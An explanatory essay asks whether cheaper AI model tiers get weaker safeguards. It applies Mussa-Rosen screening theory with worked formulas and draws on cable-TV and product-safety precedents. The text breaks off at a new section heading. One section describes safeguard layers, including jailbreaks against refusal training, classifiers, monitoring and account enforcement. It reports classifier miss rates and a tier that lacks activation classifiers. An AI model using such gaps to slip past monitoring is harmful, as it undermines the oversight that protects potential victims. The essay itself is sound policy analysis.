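# Do cheaper AI model tiers get weaker safeguards? What the Mussa-Rosen theory of quality pricing implies

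## Model tiers, safeguards and how a price menu sets quality

Companies that develop large language models sell them in tiers. Each tier is an item on the seller's price menu and offers a model, or a way of accessing one, at a given price. The most capable model is usually the most expensive. Smaller and older models cost less, and some cost almost nothing. Buyers who choose a cheap tier expect to give something up, such as skill at hard tasks. It is less obvious whether they, and everyone they deal with, also get less protection against harmful output.

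OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a typical menu. Developers pay by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, with separate prices for the text they send and the text they receive. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, has GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the top. OpenAI released both on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers gives the standard prices of the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

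| Model | Place on the menu | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardest projects | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | High-volume office and computer tasks | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Cheapest | $0.10 | $0.50 |

A token from Astra costs eighty times as much as a token from Luna. Prices also vary within a single model. Astra's "Ultrafast" setting costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times the standard rate afterward, while a customer who can wait up to eight hours for an answer pays 40 percent less than the standard rate.

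In the GPT-5.6 family of July 2026, Sol was the flagship, Terra the mid-priced model and Luna the cheap one. GPT-6 added Astra above them. The older family is still relevant because the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public account of those models' risks and protections, covers all three price levels.

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, showed that a monopolist who cannot tell its customers apart will make the cheap version worse than it would be in an efficient market, but will not degrade the top version. It does this to keep customers who would pay more from choosing the cheap version. If safeguards are a kind of quality, sellers might weaken them on cheap tiers for the same reason. But buyers at the top may instead pay to have restrictions lifted, which would reverse the pattern. Sellers may also base safeguards on a model's capabilities rather than its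 price. Or safeguards may be inadequate on every tier because so much of their benefit goes to people who aren't customers. Judging among these possibilities requires knowing what the safeguards are and exactly what Mussa and Rosen proved.

### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful output or use. AI companies combine several because each one sometimes fails.

In refusal training, developers train a model on examples of harmful requests until it declines such requests by itself. People get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get the model to help anyway. Companies therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check requests, answers or the model's internal activity and can block a response.

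OpenAI uses a two-stage classifier system for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, the "safety reasoner", compares the text with a written catalogue of threats and blocks anything in the catalogue's high-risk part. A newer kind, the activation classifier, monitors the numerical activity inside the model as it generates an answer. If the pattern resembles activity that precedes harmful output, the system withholds the text until a further check clears or blocks it. OpenAI runs the two-stage system on Sol, Terra and Luna, but the activation classifiers only on Sol and Terra.

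Monitoring uses automated systems to search for suspicious patterns across many conversations, such as a series of requests that each look innocent on their own. Account enforcement is based on what this monitoring finds. An account that crosses a set threshold gets a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then apply stricter blocking to the account, cut off its access to sensitive capabilities, or ban it. Through a trusted-access programme, OpenAI also gives users it has vetted, such as security researchers, a model with some safeguards relaxed.

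OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other. Even so, the two-stage system missed some cases in a deliberately difficult test set, catching 94.8 percent of the biological cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones. Refusal training is mostly a one-off cost for each model, whereas a classifier adds a computing cost to every conversation, including those of customers on the cheapest tier, who pay fifty cents per million tokens.

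### A seller who cannot tell buyers apart

Mussa and Rosen studied a firm that sells several versions of the same good at different levels of quality. The firm knows how many buyers of each type there are but cannot tell which type a particular buyer is, so it offers everyone the same menu and lets them choose. Economists call it screening when a firm designs a menu so that different types of buyers choose different items.

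Quality in their model is a single number, q. Each buyer takes one unit of the good or none. A buyer's type is the value that buyer puts on an extra unit of quality, written θ (theta). Someone of type θ who gets quality q at price p comes out ahead by

θq − p

and stays away if every item on the menu would leave them worse off than buying nothing. On the cost side, Mussa and Rosen require only that each further improvement cost more than the one before. The simplest cost with that property is q²/2, and with it the next small increment of quality, starting from q, costs q per unit.

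Improving a buyer's version is efficient as long as the buyer values the improvement at more than it costs, which is true while θ is greater than q. The efficient quality for type θ is therefore q = θ. A competitive market would reach this level on its own, because competition pushes the price of every version down to its cost, and each buyer then picks the version where the last bit of quality is worth just what it costs.

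In this example, half the buyers are low types with θ = 6, perhaps students, and half are high types with θ = 8, perhaps law firms. The efficient qualities are 6 and 8, which cost 18 and 32 to supply.

A seller who knew how much each buyer valued quality would charge each one the full value of the efficient version. Students would pay 36 for quality 6, and law firms would pay 64 for quality 8. Profit would be 18 per student and 32 per law firm, or 25 on average.

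This pricing fails if the seller cannot tell how much each buyer values quality. A law firm values the student version at 8 × 6 = 48 and can buy it for 36, a gain of 12, while the top version at 64 gives it no gain. Every law firm therefore buys the student version, and average profit drops to 18.

The obvious fix is to cut the price of the top version by 12, to 52. Law firms are then indifferent between it and the cheaper version. By convention, we assume they buy the top version, since a price one penny lower would make them prefer it. Profit on the top version is now 20, and average profit is 19. The 12 that the seller gives up is called information rent, the surplus a seller must leave to high types so that they do not buy the cheap item.

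But the seller can do better than 19 by making the student version slightly worse. The lower its quality, the less it tempts law firms, and the more the seller can charge for the top version. The table shows some possibilities, with the student version always priced at its full value to low types.

| Quality of cheap version | Its price | Profit per low type | Rent left to each high type | Price of top version | Profit per high type | Average profit |
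|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (efficient) | 36 | 18 | 12 | 52 | 20 | 19 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 54 | 22 | 19.75 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 6 | 58 | 26 | 19.75 |
| No cheap version | – | 0 | 0 | 64 | 32 | 16 |

The best menu is quality 4 at a price of 24 and quality 8 at a price of 56.

The table shows why some degradation is always profitable. Lowering the cheap version's quality from 6 to 5 loses the seller only 0.5 on each low type, because near the efficient level the last bit of quality brings in barely more than it costs. The same step adds 2 to the price of every top version sold. The step from 5 to 4 loses 1.5 and again gains 2. The step from 4 to 3 would lose 2.5, more than the 2 it would gain, so the seller stops at 4. Mussa and Rosen show that for small reductions from the efficient level, the loss on low types is second-order and the gain on high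 types is first-order, so a small enough reduction is profitable however few high types there are.

Lowering the cheap version's quality from 6 to 4 hurts only the high types, who don't buy it. Their surplus falls from 12 to 8, while low types get zero surplus in both cases because the seller charges them the full value of what they get. The seller's average profit rises by 1 and the average buyer's surplus falls by 2, a net loss of 1 per buyer. In a competitive market, low types would keep a surplus of 18 and high types 32, so low types lose 18 to the monopoly and high types lose 24. Mussa and Rosen found that this pattern holds in general. The buyer who values quality most gets a version of efficient quality but loses more to the monopolist than any other buyer.

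### The general formula for two types

The share of high types is μ (mu), and the two items on the menu are (q_L, p_L) and (q_H, p_H). The menu must satisfy four conditions.

1. Low types prefer their item to nothing: θ_L q_L − p_L ≥ 0.
2. High types prefer their item to nothing: θ_H q_H − p_H ≥ 0.
3. High types prefer their item to the cheap one: θ_H q_H − p_H ≥ θ_H q_L − p_L.
4. Low types prefer their item to the expensive one: θ_L q_L − p_L ≥ θ_L q_H − p_H.

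Conditions 1 and 3 bind, meaning they hold with equality at the seller's best menu. If low types had any surplus left, the seller could raise both prices by the same amount without changing anyone's choice. If high types strictly preferred the top item, the seller could raise that item's price alone.

The other two conditions then hold automatically. A high type can always buy the cheap item, which is worth more to it than to a low type, so its surplus is never below zero. A low type who bought the top item would pay θ_H for each extra unit of quality but value it at only θ_L. In the example, a student who bought the version priced at 56 would get something worth 48 to them.

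From condition 1, the cheap item's price is p_L = θ_L q_L. Putting that into condition 3 gives the price of the top item:

p_H = θ_H q_H − (θ_H − θ_L) q_L

The last term is the information rent. It depends on the gap between the types and on the quality of the cheap item, and on nothing about the top item at all. This is the hinge of the argument: the seller can shrink the rent only by lowering q_L, and has nothing to gain by touching q_H. Average profit per buyer is

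(1 − μ)(θ_L q_L − q_L²/2) + μ(θ_H q_H − (θ_H − θ_L) q_L − q_H²/2)

To find the best q_H, set the derivative with respect to q_H to zero, which gives

q_H = θ_H

Doing the same for q_L gives (1 − μ)(θ_L − q_L) = μ(θ_H − θ_L), or

q_L = θ_L − (μ/(1 − μ))(θ_H − θ_L)

The top item has the efficient quality, but the cheap item's quality falls short of its efficient level, θ_L. The shortfall grows with the gap between the types and with the ratio of high types to low types. With θ_L = 6, θ_H = 8 and equal numbers of each type, the shortfall is 2, which gives the quality of 4 found above. The cheap item's quality rises to about 5.3 if only a quarter of buyers are high types and falls to 3 if six in ten are.

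At μ = 3/4 the formula gives the cheap item a quality of zero, so the seller drops it and serves only high types, at a price of 64. Average profit is then 24, compared with 22 if the seller kept the quality-4 version on sale. In general, the seller drops the cheap item once μ reaches θ_L/θ_H. A company with many rich customers and a few poor ones has the strongest reason to degrade the cheap version or stop selling it.

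### More than two kinds of buyer

With a whole range of types the logic stays the same and the bookkeeping gets heavier. Let F(θ) be the share of buyers whose type is θ or lower, and f(θ) the density of buyers at θ. Suppose the seller gives buyers at θ a little more quality. Those buyers will pay θ per unit for it, and there are f(θ) of them. But the better version at θ makes it more tempting for everyone above to move down, so the seller has to cut the price for all 1 − F(θ) higher types by the same increment. Dividing the net gain by f(θ) gives the marginal revenue from quality at that point, and the seller's best menu sets it equal to marginal cost:

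marginal cost of q(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

An efficient menu would have θ alone on the right-hand side. The monopolist subtracts a term that is large where many buyers are above θ and few are at it. At the highest θ, no buyers are above, so F equals 1 and the term is zero.

Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Then (1 − F)/f is 10 − θ, and with the cost q²/2 the rule becomes q = 2θ − 10. A buyer of type 10 gets quality 10, which is the efficient level. Type 8 gets 6 instead of the efficient 8, and type 6 gets 2 instead of 6. The shortfall grows as the type falls, which stretches the monopolist's product line at the low end. Buyers below 5 get no offer worth taking, so half of the potential customers go unserved, whereas a competitive market would serve them all.

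Under the formula, quality can fall as θ rises where the density of buyers drops off steeply. No menu can achieve this, because buyers who care more about quality would pick the better item. The seller therefore does best by bunching, which means offering one version to a stretch of neighbouring types, at a quality where marginal cost equals marginal revenue on average over the stretch. Mussa and Rosen prove that bunching never includes the highest θ. They also mention another reason for selling few versions, which probably matters more for AI. If every version has a fixed cost, the seller offers a few separate qualities instead of a continuous range. Training a model is expensive, so a four-item menu for many millions of buyers is about what one would expect.

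Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with incomplete information*, showed that little of this depends on the particular set-up. They start with a seller who offers different quantities of one product at different total prices, and they let buyers' demand take a much more general form. Their main requirement is that whoever values one more unit most at one quantity also values it most at every other quantity. For any finite number of types, everyone except the highest then gets less than the efficient amount, and the lowest type keeps no surplus. Maskin and Riley also prove that the seller only has to keep each type of buyer from switching to the next item down the menu. If OpenAI's four models were such a menu, Sol would limit the price of Astra, Terra the price of Sol, and Luna the price of Terra, so the seller would have a reason to hold back the quality of every model except Astra.

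They then treat quantity as quality, which yields Mussa and Rosen's problem as a special case, and extend the analysis to buyers who choose both. This extension is closer to how people buy AI. A developer can buy any number of tokens from any model, and a ChatGPT subscription bundles a choice of models with a usage allowance that runs down faster on the expensive ones. When buyers choose both quality and quantity, the seller's best strategy is to sell packages whose size depends on the quality of the units.

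### Low quality is not the same as distorted quality

Under the Mussa-Rosen theory, finding that a cheap model is worse than an expensive one is not enough to conclude that the seller has held the cheap one back, although people often draw that conclusion.

In the worked example, the cheap version's quality is 4 units below the top version's. Half of that gap would exist in a perfectly efficient market, because low types value quality less and would not pay the extra cost of raising it from 6 to 8. The monopolist causes only the other half, the drop from 6 to 4. Economists call this drop a downward distortion, meaning that quality is below the efficient level for the buyer who gets it. At quality 4, a little more quality would cost 4 per unit to provide, and low types would pay 6. The seller doesn't offer it because a better cheap version would tempt high types to switch. At quality 6, the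 extra cost equals what low types would pay, so there is no distortion, even though the version is still plainly worse than the top one.

A seller distorts quality when it withholds quality that the buyer values above its cost. A cheap model that is worse because it costs less to run is therefore not distorted.

Price cuts on the GPT-5.6 family show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a cheap tier reflects low serving costs or distortion. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI lowered the price of Luna by 80 percent and that of Terra by 20 percent. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum, a million output tokens from Luna went from $6.00 to $1.20. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) attributed the cuts to better use of hardware, faster software for generating tokens, and models that take a more direct path through a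 task. On that account, Luna is cheap because it costs little to serve. But the serving gains OpenAI quantified, both from engineering work by the Sol model, were a 20 percent reduction in cost and a gain of more than 15 percent in token-generation efficiency, neither of which comes near 80 percent. Luna's own costs may have fallen much further, or OpenAI may have given up a high profit margin on it. Neither explanation would settle whether there was distortion, because that depends on whether Luna could have been a better model for a little more money.

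Speed is a more suggestive case, since the seller can vary it without changing the model. OpenAI introduced a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that offered up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price, with no change in the quality of the answers. If faster service ties up more hardware per customer, the standard speed is the economical one. If the hardware would otherwise stand idle, and standard customers wait only so that impatient ones will pay double, the standard tier is distorted in Mussa and Rosen's sense. The discount for customers who can wait eight hours looks more like an economical choice than a distortion, because patient customers let a company fill its quiet hours. Readers cannot tell from prices alone whether a tier is distorted, because that also depends on what the better version costs to supply and what buyers of the worse version would pay for it, and companies publish neither.

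The same test applies to a safeguard. Suppose a classifier adds two cents to the cost of a batch of work. If buyers of the cheap tier would pay only one cent for it, leaving it out is not a distortion. It is a distortion if they would pay five cents and the company leaves it out so that customers who care about such protection will move up to the flagship. Counting the classifiers on each tier cannot distinguish these two cases, though it is a sensible place to start.

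### What the result assumes

Mussa and Rosen wrote that they had simplified as much as was needed to show the structure of the problem. Five of their simplifications matter for applying their result to AI.

Mussa and Rosen assume a single seller. Under full competition, price equals cost on every version and the distortion disappears, because any firm that made its cheap version worse would lose those buyers to a firm that did not. The AI market is somewhere between monopoly and full competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described heated competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, with cheap Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) adding to the pressure on both. That pressure is probably strongest on the cheapest tiers, where the theory predicts the distortion. A company that still has the best model for some purpose keeps some monopoly power over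 the buyers who need it, and so has some reason to protect sales of its top tier.

The Mussa-Rosen model treats quality as having one dimension. Every buyer agrees on which version is better, and buyers differ only in how much they value quality. Language models fit this assumption less well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that the model, at a medium setting, performs on a par with GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. A buyer who had only such tasks would not see Astra as the better product. Mussa and Rosen expected virtually all of their results to hold with several dimensions of quality, as long as buyers who care more about one dimension also care more about the others. Safeguards would be a further dimension, and whether they meet that condition is an open question.

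The Mussa-Rosen model assumes that each version has a constant cost per unit, whatever else the seller supplies. That fits the computing power used to answer requests fairly well. It fits safeguards less well, because a company can design a monitoring system once and use it everywhere, as OpenAI did with the common monitor design for the GPT-5.6 family. When most of the expense is already sunk, extending a safeguard to the cheap tier costs little, so the efficient level of protection there is higher than it would seem from accounting for each tier separately. Activation classifiers are an exception, because patterns of internal activity differ from model to model and OpenAI has to train and tune a separate classifier for each.

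The Mussa-Rosen model assumes that buyers can see quality before they pay. A seller degrades the cheap version to deter buyers who would pay more for quality, which works only if those buyers notice the difference. To save money, a company might still skimp on a feature its customers can't observe, but it would be as tempted to do so on expensive tiers as on cheap ones.

The last assumption is easy to miss because Mussa and Rosen use the word "externalities" for something else. They mean that selling to low types interferes with what the seller can charge high types, which affects only the firm and its customers. Their model has no externalities in the usual sense of harms or benefits to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Its efficient quality, q = θ, depends only on the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost. For the clarity of a screen or the comfort of a train seat, those are nearly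 all that matters. But a classifier that keeps a stranger from getting help with a cyberattack mostly benefits the people who would have been attacked, and θ doesn't include their valuation. A tier can therefore be free of distortion in Mussa and Rosen's sense and still have far less protection than those people would want.

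## The view that cheaper tiers will get weaker safeguards

The most direct way to apply Mussa and Rosen's result to AI safety is to treat safeguards as a feature that buyers value, like capability. Some flagship customers would then switch to a cheap model if it had equally strong safeguards. A seller that limits the cheap tier's capability to prevent such switching would therefore limit its safeguards too.

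### Safeguards as a second kind of quality

Let s be the level of safeguards on a tier, and σ (sigma) the value a buyer puts on an extra unit of them. A buyer who gets capability q and safeguards s at price p now comes out ahead by

θq + σs − p

and the tier costs q²/2 + s²/2 to supply. Assume that the same buyers are high types in both respects, so that law firms value both capability and safeguards more than students do.

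The seller again charges low types the full value of the cheap item, θ_L q_L + σ_L s_L. A high type who bought that item would value it more than the low types do, by

(θ_H − θ_L) q_L + (σ_H − σ_L) s_L

and this is the information rent the seller has to leave. It now has two parts, and every unit of safeguards on the cheap tier adds σ_H − σ_L to what the seller must knock off the price of the top tier. The part of average profit that depends on s_L is

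(1 − μ)(σ_L s_L − s_L²/2) − μ(σ_H − σ_L) s_L

Setting its derivative to zero gives

s_L = σ_L − (μ/(1 − μ))(σ_H − σ_L)

This formula is the same as the one for the cheap tier's capability, with σ in place of θ. The rent doesn't depend on the top tier's safeguards, so the seller sets them at the efficient level, s_H = σ_H.

Suppose there are equal numbers of students and law firms, and students value a unit of safeguards at 2 while law firms value it at 3. The efficient safeguard levels are then 2 for students and 3 for law firms. In the table, capability stays at the values found earlier (4 for students and 8 for law firms), law firms get safeguards of 3, and only the safeguards on the student version vary.

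| Safeguards on student version | Its price | Price of top version | Profit per student | Profit per law firm | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (efficient) | 28 | 63 | 18 | 26.5 | 22.25 |
| 1 | 26 | 64 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 0 | 24 | 65 | 16 | 28.5 | 22.25 |

The seller's profit is highest at a level of 1. Students would pay 2 for another unit, which would cost only 1.5 to supply, so this is a downward distortion in the strict sense, not just a gap between tiers.

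The seller cuts the student version's capability by a third, from 6 to 4, but halves its safeguards. The proportional cut is larger for whichever feature the two groups differ on more in proportional terms, and law firms value safeguards 50 percent more than students do but capability only a third more. If two-thirds of buyers were law firms, the formula would put the student version's capability at 2 and its safeguards at zero, and the seller would still find it worthwhile to sell that version.

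### What has to be true of buyers and safeguards

The result depends on high-paying buyers valuing safeguards more at the margin than students do. If both groups valued them equally, the last term of the formula would be zero and students would get the efficient level. If high-paying buyers valued them less, the term would change sign and the seller would give the cheap tier more safeguards than is efficient.

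There is a decent case that the condition holds for some safeguards. A bank whose chatbot gives a customer an offensive answer risks its reputation and legal trouble, while a hobbyist who gets the same answer loses little. The case is stronger for safeguards that protect the buyer, such as filters against abusive or misleading output, than for those that restrict what the buyer can do. It also depends on buyers being able to see what protection they are getting.

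The seller must also be able to vary safeguards by tier. Companies can run a classifier on one model and not on another, and they train refusals separately for each model. Account enforcement is harder to vary, because a single account may use several tiers. OpenAI left activation classifiers out of Luna, which shows that a company can vary safeguards by tier, though cost alone could explain the decision.

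Economists have applied the same screening logic to AI subscriptions, with advertising in place of safeguards. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a monopolist that chooses the response quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. Ads make the service less useful, for instance because users trust sponsored recommendations less or withhold private details. When plans with some ads coexist with ad-free ones, the middle plans are worse than they would be without advertising. Because premium subscribers then have a worse alternative, the platform charges them more for the same service. Weak safeguards on a middle plan could have the same effect if premium customers cared about safeguards.

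### Safeguards that cost nothing to copy

The s²/2 term in the formula is a separate cost for protecting each buyer, so it doesn't fit safeguards that a company develops once and can then use on every tier.

Dall'Ara and Sartori (2024), in *Screening in Digital Monopolies*, model a seller that pays only to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it for free. The efficient menu gives every buyer the same undamaged version, because withholding quality from anyone saves nothing. A monopolist may still sell damaged goods, which are versions it deliberately makes worse to sell separately at a lower price. It also invests too little in its best version, so quality is distorted even at the top of the menu, unlike in Mussa and Rosen's model.

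For safeguards of this kind, a seller can't justify a weaker cheap tier by the need to keep its running costs low, so any shortfall is a distortion. But the same cost structure also makes a shortfall less likely in the worked example. Adding another unit of existing safeguards to the student version lets the seller charge each student 2 more but forces it to charge each law firm 1 less. With equal numbers of each, the seller gains from every added unit, so it keeps adding them until students have the same protection as law firms. Withholding safeguards is profitable only if law firms make up more than two-thirds of buyers, and then the seller withholds them all from students.

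This all-or-nothing outcome depends on each unit being worth the same as the last. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, the seller offers a range of damaged versions when the first units matter a lot to everyone and later units matter mainly to high types. If the common need is strong enough, everyone again gets the same version. So the view that cheap tiers get weaker safeguards is better supported for protection with a running cost than for protection a company can copy. Uniform protection may still be inadequate. In the example, the seller can charge everyone only the 2 per unit that students will pay, although the average buyer values a unit at 2.5, so it develops a lower level of safeguards than it should.

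### Protection sold as an upgrade

Sellers of other products have charged extra for protection, and the closest case to AI tiers is Microsoft's. Its cloud customers on standard licences got basic security logs, but only a more expensive licence included a log of each access to items in a mailbox. In June 2023 the US State Department, which had paid for the better logs, used them to discover intruders in its email. The hackers, who were based in China, had broken into accounts at about 25 organisations. On July 19 Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers much of the detailed logging at no extra charge, starting that September, and would keep their logs for 180 days instead of 90. A company that can give a feature away at a few weeks' notice was probably not withholding it mainly because of its cost. But Microsoft was facing a scandal, and companies in that position do give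 away features that are expensive to provide.

Carmakers did something similar with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It arrived on luxury cars in the mid-1990s, and for years many cheaper models offered it only as an option or not at all. In April 2007 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, required it on all new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year. The regulator put the cost at about $111 for a vehicle that already had anti-lock brakes, and expected the rule to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. Many buyers of cheap cars would presumably have paid $111 for it if they had understood what it did.

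The Boeing 737 MAX is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The aircraft had an alert to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, disagreed. The alert worked only if the airline had also bought an optional display of the sensors' readings. Faulty sensor data contributed to the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. But Boeing said in May 2019 that it had intended the alert to be standard, and that a software error, which its engineers had found in 2017, had tied it to the optional display. Boeing then made the alert standard. By that account, Boeing did not set out to sell the alert separately, although it did leave a known fault in place for more than a year.

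### Cable television with and without a rival

Whether a seller with several tiers distorts the cheap ones depends heavily on its market power. The best evidence on this comes from American cable television, which suits the theory unusually well. In the mid-1990s most cable companies were local monopolies, and they sold channels in nested bundles, where the expensive bundle contained everything in the cheap one and more.

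Crawford and Shum (2007), in *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television*, used data from 1995, when satellite television had 3.4 percent of the market for multichannel television. For each of about a thousand local markets, they used the prices of the bundles and the share of households buying each one to calculate the consumer tastes and bundle qualities that would make those figures most profitable for a Mussa-Rosen monopolist. In markets with two bundles, the quality of the cheaper one was at least 44.7 percent below what a competitive market would have supplied. In markets with three, the shortfalls were at least 30.3 percent for the cheapest and 11.1 percent for the middle one. The average gap in two-bundle markets was equivalent to slightly less than seven popular channels, such as CNN and Discovery.

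Two towns show how the customer mix matters. In Kamas, Utah, 35 percent of households took the cheaper bundle and 31 percent the better one, and the calculated shortfall was 14.9 percent. In Odessa, Texas, only 6 percent took the cheaper bundle and 60 percent the better one, and the shortfall was 25.3 percent. Because so few households in Odessa took the cheaper bundle, the company had little to lose by making it worse.

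Crawford and Shum assumed that cable companies behaved as Mussa and Rosen describe and then measured how large the distortion would have to be, so their results don't test the theory. They warn that the sizes are sensitive to the assumed shape of the cost function, though their comparison between regulated and unregulated areas is less sensitive to it. Where local authorities had obtained the power to oversee cable prices, the cheap and middle bundles were an estimated 24.1 percent better than elsewhere.

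Later work with a more flexible model reversed the main result, finding that cable companies offered too much quality. In *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019) studied the years 1997 to 2006, when satellite companies were winning customers with large, expensive packages. They measured quality by the channels in a bundle, giving more weight to those that cost cable companies more, and estimated tastes and costs separately instead of inferring both from the theory. They found that a planner who cared about the total benefit to customers and companies would cut quality by 23 percent on the cheapest bundles and 55 percent on the best ones, and would cut prices by even more.

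Crawford and colleagues attribute this to competition from satellite TV. In most nonlinear pricing models, a customer who rejects the seller's menu gets something worse or nothing at all. Cable customers could leave for something better, so cable companies had reason to improve their bundles to keep them. When Crawford and colleagues removed satellite from the model, cable companies went back to degrading quality. Even with satellite, companies with a single bundle oversupplied quality in only about 20 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for those with two bundles and 95 percent for those with three.

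This is less reassuring for buyers of cheap tiers than it sounds. At the same prices, the planner would have raised the quality of the cheapest bundles by 55 percent and that of the others by only 7 percent. The change over time also differs from the comparison with a planner. Chu (2008), in *The Effect of Satellite Entry on Product Quality for Cable Television*, followed cable systems from 1994 to 2002. Where they offered two bundles, the better one grew from an average of 19.5 channels to 27.1, while the cheaper one shrank from 10.5 to 9.0 and its inflation-adjusted price fell from $17.52 to $11.25. Some companies may have moved channels out of the cheap bundle to escape price regulation, but competition at the top of the market clearly did not raise the quality of the cheap bundles as well.

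Chu doesn't think the worse bundle necessarily hurt the people who bought it. In markets with two bundles, all kinds of customers tended to gain more from satellite's arrival where the cable company had degraded the cheap bundle or left it alone, because that preserved an inexpensive alternative. This is a good argument about television channels, but it is harder to accept when a company keeps a product cheap by removing protection against harm.

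### Which customers rivals compete for

Theory helps explain why competition has such mixed effects. Gomes, Lozachmeur and Maestri (2019), in *Nonlinear Pricing in Oligopoly*, put Mussa and Rosen's buyers in a market with several firms and let high and low types differ in how readily they switch brands. Quality at the bottom of the menu remains degraded if low types are sufficiently more willing to switch than high types. If high types switch more readily, quality at the top of the menu can become too high instead.

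In the original example, which considered capability alone, the monopolist sold quality 4 to students for 24 and quality 8 to law firms for 56. Suppose that rivals compete only for students, and the seller must leave each student a surplus of 2. It lowers the student price to 22, and has to lower the law firms' price to 54 to keep them from switching to the student version. The most profitable quality for the student version is still 4, because improving it would force the seller to cut the law firms' price by as much as before.

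Suppose rivals compete only for law firms, and the seller must leave each firm a surplus of 12. The efficient student version, quality 6 at a price of 36, would also give a law firm a surplus of 12. Law firms would gain nothing by switching to it, so the seller has no reason to degrade it. If law firms could demand a surplus of more than 16, the top version's price would fall below 48, its value to a student, and students would start to buy it. The seller would then raise the top version's quality above the efficient level, since law firms will pay more than students for the extra quality and the higher price will keep students away.

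Gomes and colleagues think something like this happened in cable television, where the viewers who cared most about quality were also the easiest to win over with a discount. They find the opposite pattern in coffee shops. They cite McManus (2007), which found that competing shops made their sweet espresso drinks inefficiently small in every size except the largest. One would expect this if buyers of the largest cups are the most loyal to their shop.

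Price competition among cheap AI models may therefore protect buyers less than one would hope. A company that has built its software around one model, negotiated a contract and passed a security review probably finds it harder to switch than a student does. If so, competition for students lowers the price of the cheap tier but does not remove the seller's reason for degrading it. Competition between flagship models matters more. If business customers can get an equally good model elsewhere, the seller already has to give them a good deal, so it has less reason to degrade the cheap tier. Competition between flagships has been intense, but this counts against the view that cheaper tiers will get weaker safeguards only if the sellers are competing for customers who are free to switch.

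Competition looks more helpful for safeguards that companies can copy for free. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model of competition, firms develop their products and then set prices. Any quality that at least two firms can supply ends up free, and only the firm with the best product makes money, by charging for what its rivals can't match. The lowest quality on offer rises, more buyers get an undamaged version, and the best version gets worse because firms earn less from developing it. On this model, every tier would include any protection that all large AI companies know how to build, and a company could charge extra only for protection that others hadn't yet developed.

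Competing firms may also have no reason to sell lesser versions. *Screening Under Competition* (Ho, 2026) gives conditions under which a firm does best to sell a single product at a single price, whatever menus its rivals post. In Ho's model, a firm chooses the quantity of a good or the probability of supplying it, production costs nothing, and a monopolist would also post a single price. The result is therefore only weak evidence about AI companies, which do sell multiple versions.

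### The argument from fairness

Economists object to a degraded cheap tier because it wastes value that buyers would have paid for, while others object because people who pay less get less protection. Failure-First (2026), a research project that tests how AI systems fail under attack, makes the second case at length, prompted by its own small test of free and paid access to the same models. Its central claim is: "Safety is not a feature. It is a condition of responsible deployment." On this view, companies may reasonably charge more for speed or a higher usage limit, but not for a lower risk of harmful output.

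Failure-First takes one argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a paying or free user would not agree to protection that depends on payment, since the free user bears the added risk while the provider keeps the savings. Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the worst off, but Failure-First sees no such benefit here. It also draws on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. On this view, an assistant that misleads or manipulates its poorer users makes it harder for them to reason about their own lives. Failure-First calls the result a "regressive safety tax", meaning that people with less money bear more risk. The argument doesn't depend on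 the provider's intent, just as a hospital's cost structure doesn't excuse giving uninsured patients worse care.

The best reply is that without a cheap or free tier many people would have no AI model at all, and a less protected one may be better than none. Ji and colleagues give this some formal support, since in their model advertising pays for useful service to people who would get nothing if the platform relied on subscriptions alone. Failure-First accepts that the reply has force, but only if the company can't make the free tier equally safe without closing it, and only if users know about the difference and can decide for themselves. The access argument therefore depends heavily on what the safeguard costs, and it is very weak for one that a company has already built and can copy for nothing.

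The fairness argument and the Mussa-Rosen model differ on who loses. In the worked example, cutting the student version's safeguards from 2 to 1 leaves students exactly as well off as before, because the version's price falls by 2, which is what the lost unit was worth to them. Law firms lose because they pay 1 more for the same product. Students are worse off only if they don't know their protection is weaker and so pay too much for it, which Failure-First believes is happening.

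A deeper disagreement concerns σ, which measures what a buyer will pay for protection. A student with little money may pay little for protection against a harm that would be as bad for them as for anyone. Even the efficient menu in the example gives students safeguards of 2 and law firms 3. An economist sees no distortion in that menu, but Failure-First calls for equal protection on every tier, so removing the monopolist's distortion would meet only part of its demand. Failure-First also acknowledges that it lacks comprehensive data on who uses free and paid access. It expects free users to include more students, small organisations and people in poorer countries. That is plausible, but a company running millions of routine requests through the cheapest model is also a low type, and it isn't disadvantaged.

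## The view that buyers at the top pay for fewer restrictions

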